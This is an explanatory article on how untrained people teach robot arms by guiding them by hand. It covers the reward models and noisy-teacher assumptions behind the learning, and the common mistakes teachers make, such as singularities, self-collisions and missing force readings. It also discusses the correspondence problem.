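# How untrained teachers distort what robots learn from being guided by hand

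## How does a robot learn what is wanted from being moved by hand?

In kinesthetic teaching, a person programs a robot without writing code by taking hold of its body and moving it through a task while its sensors record the motion. Suppose someone wants a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee from a kitchen counter to a table with an open laptop on it. The person grips the arm near its hand, guides it to lift the cup off the counter, steers it round the laptop while keeping the cup level, and sets the cup down. A learning program then turns the recording into something the robot can use when the cup starts from a different spot or the laptop has moved. Roboticists call each complete recording a demonstration.

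The method is appealing because the teacher does not need to be a roboticist. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) describes non-expert teachers as experts in the task's domain but not in robotics. A waiter, for example, has carried thousands of cups but may never have touched a robot arm. When the waiter guides the arm, the robot records any slips along with the intended movements, and it has no separate record of what the waiter meant to do.

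### What the arm records

A robot arm is too heavy to lead about by hand unless its motors help. Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support*, write the motion of such an arm as

M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ_J + τ_ext

Here q is the joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their speeds and accelerations. M is the arm's inertia, C accounts for the forces that arise when the joints are already turning, and g is the pull of gravity on each joint. On the right, τ_J is the torque that the motors deliver through the joints, and τ_ext is the torque from outside, mostly from the person. In the usual hand-guiding mode, gravity compensation, the motors supply only g(q), which cancels gravity so that the arm floats. The person has to supply the rest of the torque needed to start, stop and turn the arm. Tuma and colleagues,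 working at the robot maker KUKA, note that collecting demonstrations can take hours, that pushing against the arm's inertia becomes exhausting, and that demonstrations get worse as people tire.

What the sensors log varies with the set-up. One of the fuller recordings comes from Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DexDirect*, a system in which the operator drags the arm by a handle with one hand while a webcam copies the finger movements of the other hand onto a robot hand. It logs the joint angles of the arm and the state of the robot hand 200 times a second, touch readings 60 times a second and pictures from a camera on the wrist 30 times a second. From the joint angles, software works out where the robot's hand was at each moment. No tracking of the person's arm is necessary, and every recorded posture is one that the robot physically reached. (How far this settles the correspondence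 problem, the difficulty of mapping a human's movements onto a different body, is a separate matter.)

While a person leads the arm, the motors are not carrying out movement commands, so the recording contains positions but no actions, which many learning methods need. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) recover the actions by resetting the task and having the arm replay the recorded positions. At each step, they log the displacement from the arm's current position to the recorded one as the action. The replay also gives video without the teacher's hands and body, which are in the picture during the first run. The system in *KineDex* (2025) instead uses an image model to paint the operator out of the video.

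Contact force is harder to recover than position. A robot's hand is in the same position whether it rests on a table or presses hard on it, so a log recorded without a force sensor looks the same in both cases. Li and colleagues had no force sensor. If the first replay failed, as it could when the arm had to press the pump of a sanitizer bottle, they ran another with an added term to make up for the missing force.

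No sensor records the reason for a movement. The teacher may have swung the cup wide of the laptop to avoid spilling coffee on it, or because a chair was in the teacher's way, and the joint angles would be identical in both cases. Chernova and Thomaz describe a related case, in which the teacher bases a decision on something the robot's cameras never see, such as an object behind the robot. They observe that this can make it impossible for the robot to learn the task correctly.

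Teachers can also step in after the robot has begun to work alone. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) distinguishes these physical corrections from demonstrations by what the robot is doing. During a demonstration, the robot is passive and the person moves it through the entire task. During a correction, the robot is already executing its own trajectory, and the person pushes or pulls it to change part of that trajectory. For example, if the arm is carrying a cup too high, the person might press it down for a second. Many controllers treat such a push as a disturbance, give way to it, and return to the old plan once the person lets go. Others treat it as evidence of what the person wants, so they also treat accidental pushes as evidence.

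### Three kinds of learner

One approach is to fit a statistical model to the movement itself. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which the teacher gives several demonstrations under slightly different conditions. The program pools the recorded points, each a time and a position, and fits a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to them. For every moment of the task, the mixture gives an average position and a spread around it. The average becomes the trajectory to follow, and the program uses the spread to infer which parts of the movement matter. If the cup took a different route each time but always arrived at the same coaster, the spread is wide in the middle and narrow at the end, so the robot treats the end as a constraint. A related family of methods, dynamic movement primitives, can learn from a single demonstration.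 *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) describes the mechanism as a damped spring that pulls the arm towards its goal, plus a forcing term that bends the motion into the demonstrated shape. Moving the goal moves the end of the trajectory but keeps its general shape. However, a single demonstration has no spread, so the program cannot infer which parts of the shape mattered.

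Behaviour cloning learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for whatever the robot senses, rather than a single trajectory. A neural network trains on pairs of states (camera images, joint angles, sometimes touch) and the actions that went with them, and learns to produce similar actions in similar states. Li and colleagues use a diffusion policy, a common current form. During training, the program adds random noise to recorded actions and the network learns to predict that noise. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a usable action is left. Their network predicts sixteen actions ahead, and the robot carries out eight before taking new sensor readings. Kim and colleagues trained a policy of this type on demonstrations from DexDirect, and it reached a 90% success rate at picking up a cube and putting it in the right place.

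Inverse reinforcement learning infers what the teacher was trying to achieve. It produces an objective, or reward function, that scores any possible trajectory, and the robot plans its own movement to make that score as high as it can. The planned movement need not resemble the teacher's. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, see the advantage in generalisation: if a person has corrected the arm so that it passes closer to one table, the robot will pass closer to a second table as well. If the robot misreads the person, it will carry that mistake into new situations too.

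Only inverse reinforcement learning writes the objective down, as numbers that an engineer can inspect. The statistical model has something similar. Billard and colleagues describe a metric of imitation, a set of weights on the parts of a skill that expresses the user's intentions quantitatively, and the narrow and wide stretches of the model partly serve as those weights. But the model records that the wrist angle hardly varied, not that spilling is bad. In a cloned policy the objective is even harder to identify, because it is spread through the parameters of a network trained only to match actions. If the waiter tilted the cup in most of the demonstrations, the policy tilts it, and no number records how important it is to keep the cup level.

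### The reward and the model of the teacher

The most common reward function in this literature is linear. In the notation of Losey and colleagues it reads

R(ξ;θ) = θ·Φ(ξ)

ξ is a trajectory, the sequence of states that the arm passes through. Φ(ξ) is a list of features, measurable aspects of behaviour such as how level the cup is or how low it travels, each added up along the trajectory. θ is a list of weights, one per feature, that set how much each feature raises or lowers the score. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, which gives the total score, R. An engineer usually chooses the features beforehand, so the robot only has to learn θ.

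That division of labour fails when the robot's list lacks a feature the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants the robot to keep cups close to the table when its list has no feature for distance to the table. No setting of θ can then express that preference. Mehta and Losey replace the weighted list with a neural network for this reason, but the linear form is still used because it is easy to compute with and interpret.

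To get from a demonstration to θ, the robot also needs an assumption about how people demonstrate. If it took every demonstration as perfect, a single wobble would rule out the correct weights. The usual assumption is a noisily optimal teacher:

P(ξ|θ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ;θ))

The probability that a teacher with weights θ shows the trajectory ξ rises exponentially with the trajectory's score. The program divides the exponential by its sum over all the trajectories the teacher could have shown, so that the probabilities add up to one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call these alternatives the choice set. For a demonstration they take it to be every possible trajectory, and for a correction every displacement the person could have given the arm. The robot never observes the choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference.

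The number β is the teacher's assumed reliability. The formula describes someone who moves the arm at random when β = 0, and approaches describing someone who always shows a best possible trajectory as β grows without limit.

An invented example with two features, levelness and lowness, and two possible demonstrations shows how the parts work together. Trajectory A keeps the cup level but rather high, with feature totals of 1 and 0.5. Trajectory B keeps it low but tilted, with totals of 0.5 and 1. A teacher who cares mostly about spills has weights (4, 2), which give A a score of 5 and B a score of 4. A teacher who cares mostly about keeping the cup low has weights (2, 4), which give A a score of 4 and B a score of 5. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two kinds of teacher, and the teacher then demonstrates A. With β = 1, the formula gives A a probability of about 73% under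 the first set of weights and 27% under the second, so the robot's probability that the teacher cares mostly about spills rises to about 73%. With β = 5, the same demonstration raises it above 99%.

If the teacher wanted the cup low and showed A only because the arm was awkward to push down, a robot that assumes a reliable teacher becomes almost certain of the wrong objective after one example. Assuming a less reliable teacher slows this down but doesn't prevent it, because the arm will be just as awkward in the next demonstration. Five demonstrations of A at β = 1 carry the same weight as one at β = 5. The formula allows for random errors, but it can't distinguish an error that always goes the same way from a preference.

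The exponential form goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, who chose the distribution over behaviour that adds the fewest assumptions beyond matching what people demonstrated (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Jeon and colleagues derive it as the behaviour of someone who settles for a trajectory that is good enough on average. Neither argument rests on measurements of untrained people guiding a robot arm by hand. The model is still standard, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it, with a linear reward, to both demonstrations and corrections. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current methods that keep a probability for each possible reward need the designer to fix β in advance, and a wrong value can bias what the robot learns.

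### Where the distortion comes in

Distortion is any difference between what the teacher wants, what the teacher shows, and what the robot learns. Some of it comes from the teacher, who may carry a cup high despite wanting it low. The rest comes from the robot, which may lack the relevant feature, assume the wrong value of β, or mistake an accidental movement for something the teacher wants.

It is hard for a robot to tell whether a teacher doesn't care about a feature of the task or wasn't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a teacher who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. They give each feature its own reliability β_i, and the feature enters the formula only through the product of β_i and its weight θ_i. If the product is close to zero for the laptop, the teacher may not care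 about it, or may care but not have been attending to it. The demonstrations are equally probable in both cases, so more of the same kind will not show which is true.

The teacher's share of the gap depends on skill at the task, which the waiter has, and on skill at moving the robot, which carrying cups does little to train. Many arms have more joints than they need to place the hand, so the elbow can swing while the hand stays still, and the person has to manage both. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that skill at moving the robot is the scarcer of the two. Eight people, five of whom had never tried kinesthetic teaching, did three tasks on a test board with one hand. They then taught the same tasks to a robot arm, by guiding it and by two kinds of remote control, and the robot replayed each recording. Replays of hand-guided demonstrations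 succeeded 88% of the time at picking up a peg, 83% at touching a point with a probe and 58% at wrapping a cable. Across all the teaching methods, the most common failures were slipped grasps, imprecise alignment and unfinished wrapping. Misunderstandings of the goal were rare. The participants had just done the tasks by hand and could hardly have mistaken the goal, so the study offers little evidence about teachers who are unsure what they want. But because the robot replayed the recordings without a learning program, the failures must have come from the recordings or their playback, not from a wrong feature or a wrong β.

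## What mistakes do untrained people make when they guide a robot arm?

In 1995 Kaiser, Friedrich and Dillmann sorted the flaws in human demonstrations into three kinds, which *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization* (Sakr, Li and colleagues, 2022) summarises. Unnecessary actions do nothing for the goal, incorrect actions make the demonstration less useful, and "unmotivated" actions depend on something the robot has no sensor for. The teacher has a reason for an unmotivated action, but nothing in the robot's data explains it.

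A waiter who guides the arm through the coffee task could make all three mistakes. Lifting the cup, setting it down to get a better hold on the arm and lifting it again adds an unnecessary action. Tilting the wrist until coffee spills is an incorrect action. If the waiter slows down because the cup is full, but the robot records only its joint angles, the slowdown is unmotivated, and a robot that copies it will also move slowly with a half-empty cup.

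Some of these flaws are easier to find afterwards than others. A repeated lift shows up in the shape of the path, and Sakr and colleagues mention a metric that flags unnecessary actions so that the experimenter can decide whether to keep the demonstration. Kaiser, Friedrich and Dillmann found it difficult to tell incorrect actions from correct ones. Tilting the wrist is wrong when carrying coffee and right when pouring it, even though the joint angles can be identical. Sakr and colleagues suggest countering unmotivated actions with methods that record from the robot's own body, such as kinesthetic teaching. That can help when the teacher reacts to something the arm also registers, such as the resistance of a stuck drawer, but not when the teacher relies on sight or hearing, as the waiter does when judging the coffee by eye.

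### Force, singularities and self-collisions

Kaiser's categories concern the task, but a teacher can do the task well and still handle the robot badly. In *A Comparison of Types of Robot Control for Programming by Demonstration*, Fischer, Kirstein and colleagues (2016) identified three common errors of this kind: putting too much pressure on the gripper's fingers, moving the arm into a singularity, and making the arm collide with itself. Sakr and colleagues point out that the study did not examine how these errors affect the robot's learning.

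Untrained people may damage the gripper's fingers by using them as a convenient handle to drag a heavy arm. They may also fail to notice the forearm getting close to the robot's base while they are watching the gripper.

A singularity is less obvious, because nothing bumps or bends. It is a posture in which the arm cannot move its hand in some direction, and the simplest case is an arm stretched out straight. The joints and the hand are related by

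ẋ = J(q)q̇

where ẋ is the velocity of the hand, q̇ the speeds of the joints, and J(q) the Jacobian, a matrix that depends on the current posture. At a singularity, there is a direction in which no combination of joint speeds will move the hand. Imagine a flat arm with a shoulder, an elbow and two segments of 40 centimetres each, whose elbow is bent by an angle φ away from straight. To draw the hand towards the shoulder at a speed of v metres per second, the elbow has to turn at v/(0.4 sin(φ/2)) radians per second. For a hand speed of 10 centimetres per second, that is about 20 degrees per second when the elbow is at a right angle. When the elbow is 4 degrees short of straight, it is about 410 degrees per second. At exactly straight, the formula has no answer.

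The same geometry makes the arm feel stiff to the teacher. A force F on the hand produces joint torques τ = JᵀF, where Jᵀ is the transpose of the same matrix. If the person pushes along the line of the straight arm, the torque is zero no matter how hard they push. A sideways nudge at the elbow would free the arm, but a beginner has no particular reason to try it.

The robot may have difficulty only later, when it reproduces the motion. It can pass through the posture as the teacher did if it replays the recorded joint angles. But if it has learned a path for the hand and must work out the joint movements itself, it has to invert J, which produces extreme joint speeds near the singularity. Sakr and colleagues used a damped inverse, a standard remedy that limits these speeds but introduces some error in the hand's position.

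In *Investigating the Impact of Robot Degree of Redundancy on Learning from Demonstration*, Bilal, Chacon and colleagues (2026) counted how often beginners fail. They recruited 24 university students with no experience of research or industrial robots to guide a seven-joint arm through two tasks: pressing two buttons on adjacent sides of a box, and picking up an upright block and lowering it partway into a hole. The students did each task with all the joints free and again with the sixth joint locked, aiming for five successful demonstrations each time. They failed in 118 of 365 attempts at the button task and 48 of 289 at the block task. Bilal and colleagues attribute most failures to pushing a joint past its limit, using too much force, and self-collision. Two of these causes are also on Fischer's list. Singularities were not among the main causes, although the students found them harder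 to manage when all seven joints were free.

Locking a joint added about 26 seconds to a button demonstration and 33 seconds to a block demonstration, even though it left one joint fewer to manage. Bilal and colleagues reason that a locked joint rules out many of the postures that would have done the job, so a beginner has to search for one that still works. But the free arm's extra mobility gave its segments more chances to hit each other.

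The order of the two conditions mattered on the button task. Students who started with the locked arm failed in 44% of their attempts, then in only 3% once the joint was free. Those who started with the free arm failed in 22%, then in 45% once the joint was locked. Practice with the locked arm seems to have made the free arm much easier to guide. Bilal and colleagues also say that starting with the free arm improved performance with the locked one, but students failed with the locked arm in 45% of attempts after that practice and 44% without it, which doesn't support the claim.

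### Twenty-eight beginners and a sponge

*How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions* (Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer experiment on how far beginners get with nobody in the room to help. The 28 participants were students at the University of Waterloo, aged 18 to 31, and none was a roboticist. Seven had programmed a robot before, mostly at high school. Each came for five sessions on different days to teach Pepper, a humanoid robot with a sponge attached to its left hand.

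Every session had four cleaning tasks. In two of them, the student guided Pepper's arm to clear small objects, such as paper clips, from an area of a table and then from a larger area. In the other two, the student guided the arm to wipe marker patterns off a whiteboard, again with the larger area second. Pepper explained each task aloud and switched off the motors in its arm so that the student could move it. At the start of a session, Pepper warned the student not to stretch the arm too far or knock it against the robot's body. It gave no advice about where to hold the arm or what path to take, and there was no time limit. An experimenter watched through one-way mirrors and corrected Pepper's position by remote control.

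Aliasghari and colleagues measured success as the percentage of the area the student had cleaned. A researcher estimated this from unlabelled pictures shown in random order, and a second researcher who rated a quarter of them agreed closely. Average success over the four tasks was 78.5% in the first session, then 85.2%, 89.7%, 89.1% and 91.2% in the next four. Most of the improvement had happened by the third session. The students also became faster and rated the work as less effort.

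The teachers learned, in part, to use more of the arm. In the first table task, they turned one of Pepper's elbow joints through an average of 41 degrees in the first session and 66 degrees in the third. When the arm moves through only a small range, it misses the far parts of the board, however well the teacher knows how to wipe a table.

The averages conceal large differences between people. Aliasghari and colleagues grouped the students by their scores on the two table tasks, using a clustering algorithm that puts people with similar results together. Nine were high achievers, who averaged at least 80% in every session. Fifteen were improvers, who started lower but each reached at least 87.5% in some later session. The remaining four were low achievers, whose best session average was 67.5% and who showed no noticeable improvement. (Sakr and colleagues found fast and slow adapters in their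 own study, but no group that failed to adapt.)

The groups also held the arm differently. Low achievers mostly used one hand, and used both about a third as much as the others. They rarely held Pepper's upper arm, and none of them touched it in the third session. They also spent more of the time not guiding the robot's hand. High achievers changed their grip more often than the other groups in every session, and guided the upper arm more over time. Improvers increasingly used both hands and held the upper arm, especially during the early sessions. They also changed their grip less often over time, as if they had found a method and kept to it.

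The difference has a plausible mechanical explanation. Someone who holds only the robot's hand has to turn the shoulder indirectly, by pulling on everything in between. A second hand on the upper arm can move the shoulder directly while the first keeps the sponge on the table. Across the 28 students, using both hands was associated with greater success and slightly longer demonstrations. But the students chose how to hold the arm, so the better teachers may have used two hands because they already understood how it moved. Aliasghari and colleagues did not run separate statistical tests on the lowest group because it had only four people.

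The best grip probably also depends on the robot. Pepper's arm has five joints, while the arm that Bilal and colleagues used has seven. Students who began with one of those seven joints locked handled the joints nearer the base more while it was locked. Once it was free, they discovered that they could work more efficiently by holding the arm close to its gripper. Advice to hold the upper arm may therefore suit Pepper better than a more flexible arm.

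Two features of the Waterloo experiment limit what the 91.2% means. All the participants were students, and Aliasghari and colleagues acknowledge that a more varied group might have contained more low achievers. More importantly, Pepper did not learn anything. At the end of each session, it cleaned another table by playing one of three prepared movements, which cleared all, some or none of the objects. The experimenter picked the movement closest to the student's results, which kept the students motivated and gave them a rough idea of how they had done. The scores measure how much of the surface a person cleaned with the robot's arm, not how well a robot would clean after learning from the recording. A student could cover the whole board with hesitant, overlapping strokes and still score 100%.

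### Where teachers look

Beginners may handle the arm badly partly because it draws their attention away from the task. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) tested this with eye-tracking glasses. They recruited ten people who had operated or worked with a robot arm and ten who had never operated a robot. The participants taught a seven-joint arm to pour dry pasta from cups into bowls and to place a ladle on a table. They also performed both tasks with their own hands in view of the robot's camera.

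Saran's participants taught the hand-guided part with keyframes, which means they gave the robot a sparse series of postures instead of recording the whole movement. *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) examined this method. A wobble between two keyframes isn't recorded, but the teacher has to decide which postures to record. Some participants divided the pour into several keyframes, turning the gripper a little further each time until the cup was empty, while others turned the wrist once and marked the end.

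Novices and experts both spent most of their time looking at the objects that mattered for the task. On average, novices looked at the gripper more than experts did, and Saran and colleagues suggest that the novices were struggling to move the arm. The difference was not statistically significant in either the pouring task (p = 0.813) or the placement task (p = 0.178). Problems with the eye tracker left sixteen people per task in the comparison, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

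Aliasghari and colleagues provide better evidence that experience changes where people look, because they followed the same people over time. Their students looked less at the robot's hand in later sessions, and in later tasks within a session. But after allowing for the session and other factors, students who looked at the hand more tended to clean more of the surface, so looking at it more was not a sign of bad teaching. Aliasghari and colleagues suggest that the experienced students may have been checking the robot's elbow and shoulder for collisions instead, but they did not measure where else people looked.

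Demonstrations differed much more between people using their own hands and people moving the robot's arm than between novices and experts. People took between 1.5 and about 25 seconds to demonstrate a task with their own hands, and two to seven minutes with the robot's arm. In the pouring task, their gaze switched between objects twelve times as often when they guided the arm, and they also glanced at the gripper. The longer duration explains some of this increase, which occurred among experts as well as novices.

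Gaze can also show what the teacher intended when the arm's movement doesn't. In the ladle task, Saran and colleagues asked people to place the ladle either to the left of a red plate or to the right of a yellow bowl. The plate and bowl stood side by side, so both instructions led to the same spot, but people looked longer at whichever object the instruction had mentioned. The difference was statistically significant for novices guiding the arm.

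Saran and colleagues then added these looking times to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Their program rated an objective as less likely if it put little weight on an object the teacher had looked at for a long time. They tested the method in simulation with the plate and bowl in 100 arrangements, and measured how far the robot's chosen placement fell short of the best one under the true objective. With five guided demonstrations, using gaze data reduced that shortfall by 54% on average.

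### Clumsiness and misunderstanding

People make errors either because they cannot make the arm do what they intend or because they intend the wrong thing, not knowing what the robot records or how it will use the recording. Self-collisions, overstrained joints and half-wiped boards are mostly errors of the first kind. The students in Waterloo presumably all knew how to wipe a whiteboard, and most got better at doing it through Pepper's arm without anyone explaining how robots learn. The slipped grasps and poor alignment that Vanc and colleagues saw in people who had just done the tasks by hand also suggest difficulty handling the arm.

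A teacher can guide an arm smoothly into a singularity without knowing that the posture is bad, partly because they don't know enough about the robot's body. *Human-Agent Interaction and Machine Learning*, an early discussion of the problem, describes two ways to close such a gap when a teacher tells a learner which action would have been best. Either the teacher knows what actions the learner can take and phrases the advice accordingly, or the learner translates the advice into its own actions. Hand guidance partly spares the teacher this work because a person can only lead the arm into postures it can reach, though a reachable posture may still be a poor one to learn from.

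Other misunderstandings concern the recording. One of the four low achievers in Waterloo gave Pepper spoken instructions while guiding its arm. Pepper was logging joint positions, so a program learning from that log would have received none of the explanation. Pepper also asked people not to shift its base, yet some pushed it far enough that Aliasghari and colleagues had to discard scores. Joint angles give the hand's position relative to the base, so if the base moves during a demonstration, the same angles put the sponge somewhere else on the table. The result doesn't show whether those students forgot the request, did not see why it mattered or pushed too hard.

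Practice may do little to correct a teacher's misunderstanding of how the robot learns. Sakr and colleagues warn that people who don't understand what the robot learns, or how, can make the same errors consistently. A teacher who believes that the robot learns the goal and ignores the details has no reason to remove a pointless detour, and may leave out situations that the robot will later face. With more practice, this teacher would demonstrate the task more smoothly but still include the detour.

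Even in a carefully annotated demonstration, it is often unclear why the teacher departed from efficient behaviour. In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed demonstrations of a long robot task by 40 people in a public space. They found that these departures followed systematic patterns, which they sorted into four types: exploration, mistakes, alignment and pauses. Only one of these is a mistake in the everyday sense. In a hand-guided demonstration, a teacher might pause to work out where to put the other hand, or because they assume the robot ignores the time when nothing moves. The joint angles stay constant in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

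Researchers have measured teachers' clumsiness better than their misunderstandings, largely because an experimenter can see an unpressed button or a dirty patch of table as soon as the teacher lets go. A false belief about what the robot has learned becomes apparent only when the robot acts on its own, but Pepper's performances at the end of each session were prepared in advance.

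## Does guiding the robot's own body remove the correspondence problem?

If a waiter shows a robot how to carry coffee by carrying it, the robot has to translate the movement to its own body, because the waiter's arm has different proportions, bends in different places and ends in a five-fingered hand. This is the correspondence problem, and it covers differences in sensors as well as in bodies. Many roboticists recommend hand guidance because the teacher moves the robot's own arm, which seems to leave nothing to translate.

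### Matching one body to another

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe the problem for animals, robots and software in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*. An imitator has to find actions of its own that lead from a starting state corresponding to the demonstrator's through corresponding subgoals, possibly while responding to corresponding events. The two bodies need not be similar. Dolphins that imitate people, for example, treat their tail as the counterpart of human legs.

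Formally, a correspondence consists of a relation Φ, which pairs states of the teacher with states of the imitator, and a relation Ψ, which pairs their sequences of actions. The two have to satisfy this condition:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ

Here x is a state of the teacher, y is a state of the robot, s and t are sequences of actions, and xs is the state the teacher reaches by carrying out s from x. In words, corresponding actions from corresponding states must lead to corresponding states. A state includes the surroundings as well as the body, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn count sensory events as actions.

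Many correspondences can satisfy the condition, so someone has to choose a measure of error to decide which matches are good. If the measure compares only the end results, a robot that slides a cup along the counter counts as having copied a waiter who carried it.

Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, divide the translation into two mappings. The record mapping converts what the teacher did and sensed into recorded data. The embodiment mapping converts that data into states and actions the robot can use. The method in *A Modular Approach to the Embodiment of Hand Motions from Human Demonstrations* (2022) needs both. It infers the state of a person's hand from motion capture (the record mapping) and transfers that state to a robot hand with different joints (the embodiment mapping).

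Hand guidance may make both mappings unnecessary, but sources differ on how fully it removes the correspondence problem. Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, write that recording on the robot with its own sensors "eliminates the correspondence problem", and *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution* (2022) makes the same claim. Chernova and Thomaz call the problem largely eliminated. Calinon (2019) says only that guidance simplifies it, and adds that the user doesn't perform the task themselves and can control only a limited number of joints.

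### What guidance settles

Guiding the robot's own body removes the correspondence problem for posture, because the robot can use the logged joint angles without converting them. The problem remains when robots learn from videos of people, and *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes it as particularly acute there because people and robots differ in how they look and move.

*Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations* (Praveena, Subramani and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes plausible demonstrations, which use a strategy within the robot's capabilities, from feasible ones, which follow a path the robot can execute. Rolling a block over between the fingertips is implausible for a simple two-fingered gripper. Pinching the block and turning the wrist is plausible, but it is infeasible if the wrist reaches a joint limit halfway. Someone who guides the arm by hand can't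 give an implausible or infeasible demonstration, because they have only the robot's gripper and joints to work with.

People who guide the arm by hand can also feel its joint limits. In one task Li and colleagues tested, the arm had to pick up a glass, turn it upside down and set it down elsewhere, and the best path ran close to those limits. Hand-guided paths largely overlapped, but paths steered remotely spread widely, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the people steering were struggling.

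However, guiding the robot's body guarantees only that the recorded motion is feasible. Li and colleagues recorded and replayed the positions of the robot's hand and left the elbow to the controller, so the arm may not have passed through the postures the teacher used. A learning program also generates new paths, and Praveena and colleagues point out that these can be infeasible even when every demonstration was feasible.

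Guidance doesn't help with changes in the task either. Billard and colleagues count a different object, like a different body, as a correspondence problem. If the waiter guides the arm with an espresso cup and the robot later has to carry a tall mug, the recorded joint angles don't determine where on the mug the gripper should close.

### The missing push

The condition that Nehaniv and Dautenhahn set out applies to actions as well as states. During a guided demonstration, the person moves the arm while the motors only hold it up against gravity. When the robot repeats the movement, the motors have to move the arm as well as hold it up.

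Hand guidance is hard to classify. Chernova and Thomaz treat it as a variant of teleoperation, in which the robot records from its own sensors while the teacher operates it. Li and colleagues call it shadowing, because the robot's actions come only from replaying the demonstration.

The difference matters most when the robot has to press on something. Suppose a person grips the arm near its hand and holds down the pump of a soap bottle with 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. The arm is at rest, so the speed and acceleration terms in its equation of motion vanish, leaving g(q) = τ_J + τ_ext. The motors supply g(q), so τ_ext, the total external torque, must be zero, meaning the person's push and the pump's resistance cancel out. Friction aside, the joint torque sensors give the same reading as they would if the arm were hovering in that posture.

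A force sensor in the wrist can measure the contact force if the person holds the arm above the sensor. If they hold the gripper instead, the reading combines their push with the force from the pump. This may explain why two surveys give different advice. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) favours hand guidance over teleoperation for capturing realistic forces, and describes a project that used a touch sensor to record the gentle insertion of a capacitor into a circuit board. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) recommends teleoperation for contact tasks, on the grounds that torque readings are unreliable when a person is guiding the arm.

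Without a force reading, a robot replaying a demonstration can push too weakly. The controller that Li and colleagues used acts like a spring, pushing harder the further the hand is from its commanded position. In a hypothetical case, the controller pushes with 4 newtons per centimetre of distance, and the pump needs 20 newtons to move down 2 centimetres. When the hand is at the top of the stroke, commanding the recorded bottom position produces only 8 newtons, so the pump doesn't move.

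Li and colleagues worked around this for the sanitizer bottle by running a corrected second replay, but that doubled the replay time and made the actions jerky. Pressing the pump was the only one of their three tasks in which guided demonstrations did not produce the best policy.

Remote control can cause the opposite error. *SEED-UMI* (2026), which describes a hand exoskeleton shared between person and robot, warns that a remote operator is separated from the contact. The replay can then drive the hand too far and damage fragile objects.

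### What the teacher and the cameras see

Chernova and Thomaz note that a robot's camera doesn't detect changes the way a person's eyes do, and guiding the arm by hand doesn't remove this difference. In the probing task of Vanc and colleagues, a door sometimes covered the point that the robot had to touch. Participants could see the door and adapted their demonstrations to it. The replay tests matched each recording to the scene where it was made, so the robot never had to detect the door and choose a response.

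The teacher also appears in the camera images. A network trained on video of a guided demonstration could learn to rely on the human hand beside the gripper, which will be absent when the robot works alone. Replaying the motion without the teacher gives clean images, but only if someone first puts every object back and the robot then succeeds. KineDex instead edits the person out of the images, which depends on an image model to fill in what the person's body hid.

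Even clean pictures don't show everything the teacher saw. The policies in Li's study received one view from a wrist camera and one from an external camera, so if the teacher reacted to something outside both views, that action would still be unmotivated in Kaiser's sense.

### The neglected elbow

A teacher can neglect an arm's spare joints. *Learning Singularity Avoidance* (Manavalan and Howard, 2018) gives the example of an office worker teaching a robot to open a filing cabinet. The worker focuses on the drawer and probably chooses whatever grip and pose feel comfortable. If the arm starts fully stretched and the worker guides it straight back towards its base, the movement begins at a singularity, where the robot may later move unpredictably.

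Manavalan and Howard split the arm's motion into two parts:

u = A†b + Nπ

u is the action, such as a set of joint speeds. A describes how the joints affect the part of the motion that the task constrains, and b is the motion the task requires, here along the line of the drawer. A† is the pseudo-inverse of A, which converts that motion into joint speeds. π is whatever else the joints are doing, and N removes any part of π that would disturb the task. The teacher may think only about b, but the robot records the sum, including an elbow movement that the teacher never thought about.

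The manipulability index, μ = √det(AAᵀ), measures how close a posture is to a singularity, where it falls to zero. For the flat arm with two 40-centimetre segments from the previous section, the index equals 0.16 sin φ, where φ is the elbow's angle from straight. It is 0.16 when the elbow is at a right angle and about 0.011 when the elbow is bent 4 degrees from straight.

Their program estimates A from the demonstrations, then uses the spare joints to raise μ while the hand performs the task. In principle, this lets the robot learn the drawer's motion without copying the worker's elbow posture. But the method assumes that the same rule governed the spare joints throughout the demonstrations. Manavalan and Howard built that consistency into their simulated data, and a beginner who changes grip between attempts may not move the joints so consistently.

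Their account of the office worker is a thought experiment, but Vanc and colleagues raise the same concern after their own study. They say a user can guide the arm into a posture that completes the immediate movement but is less suitable for replay or for the next part of the task. This mattered especially, they say, when the arm had to wrap a cable around a fixture. A user who thinks only about the gripper could finish half a loop with the arm in a posture from which it can't easily continue.

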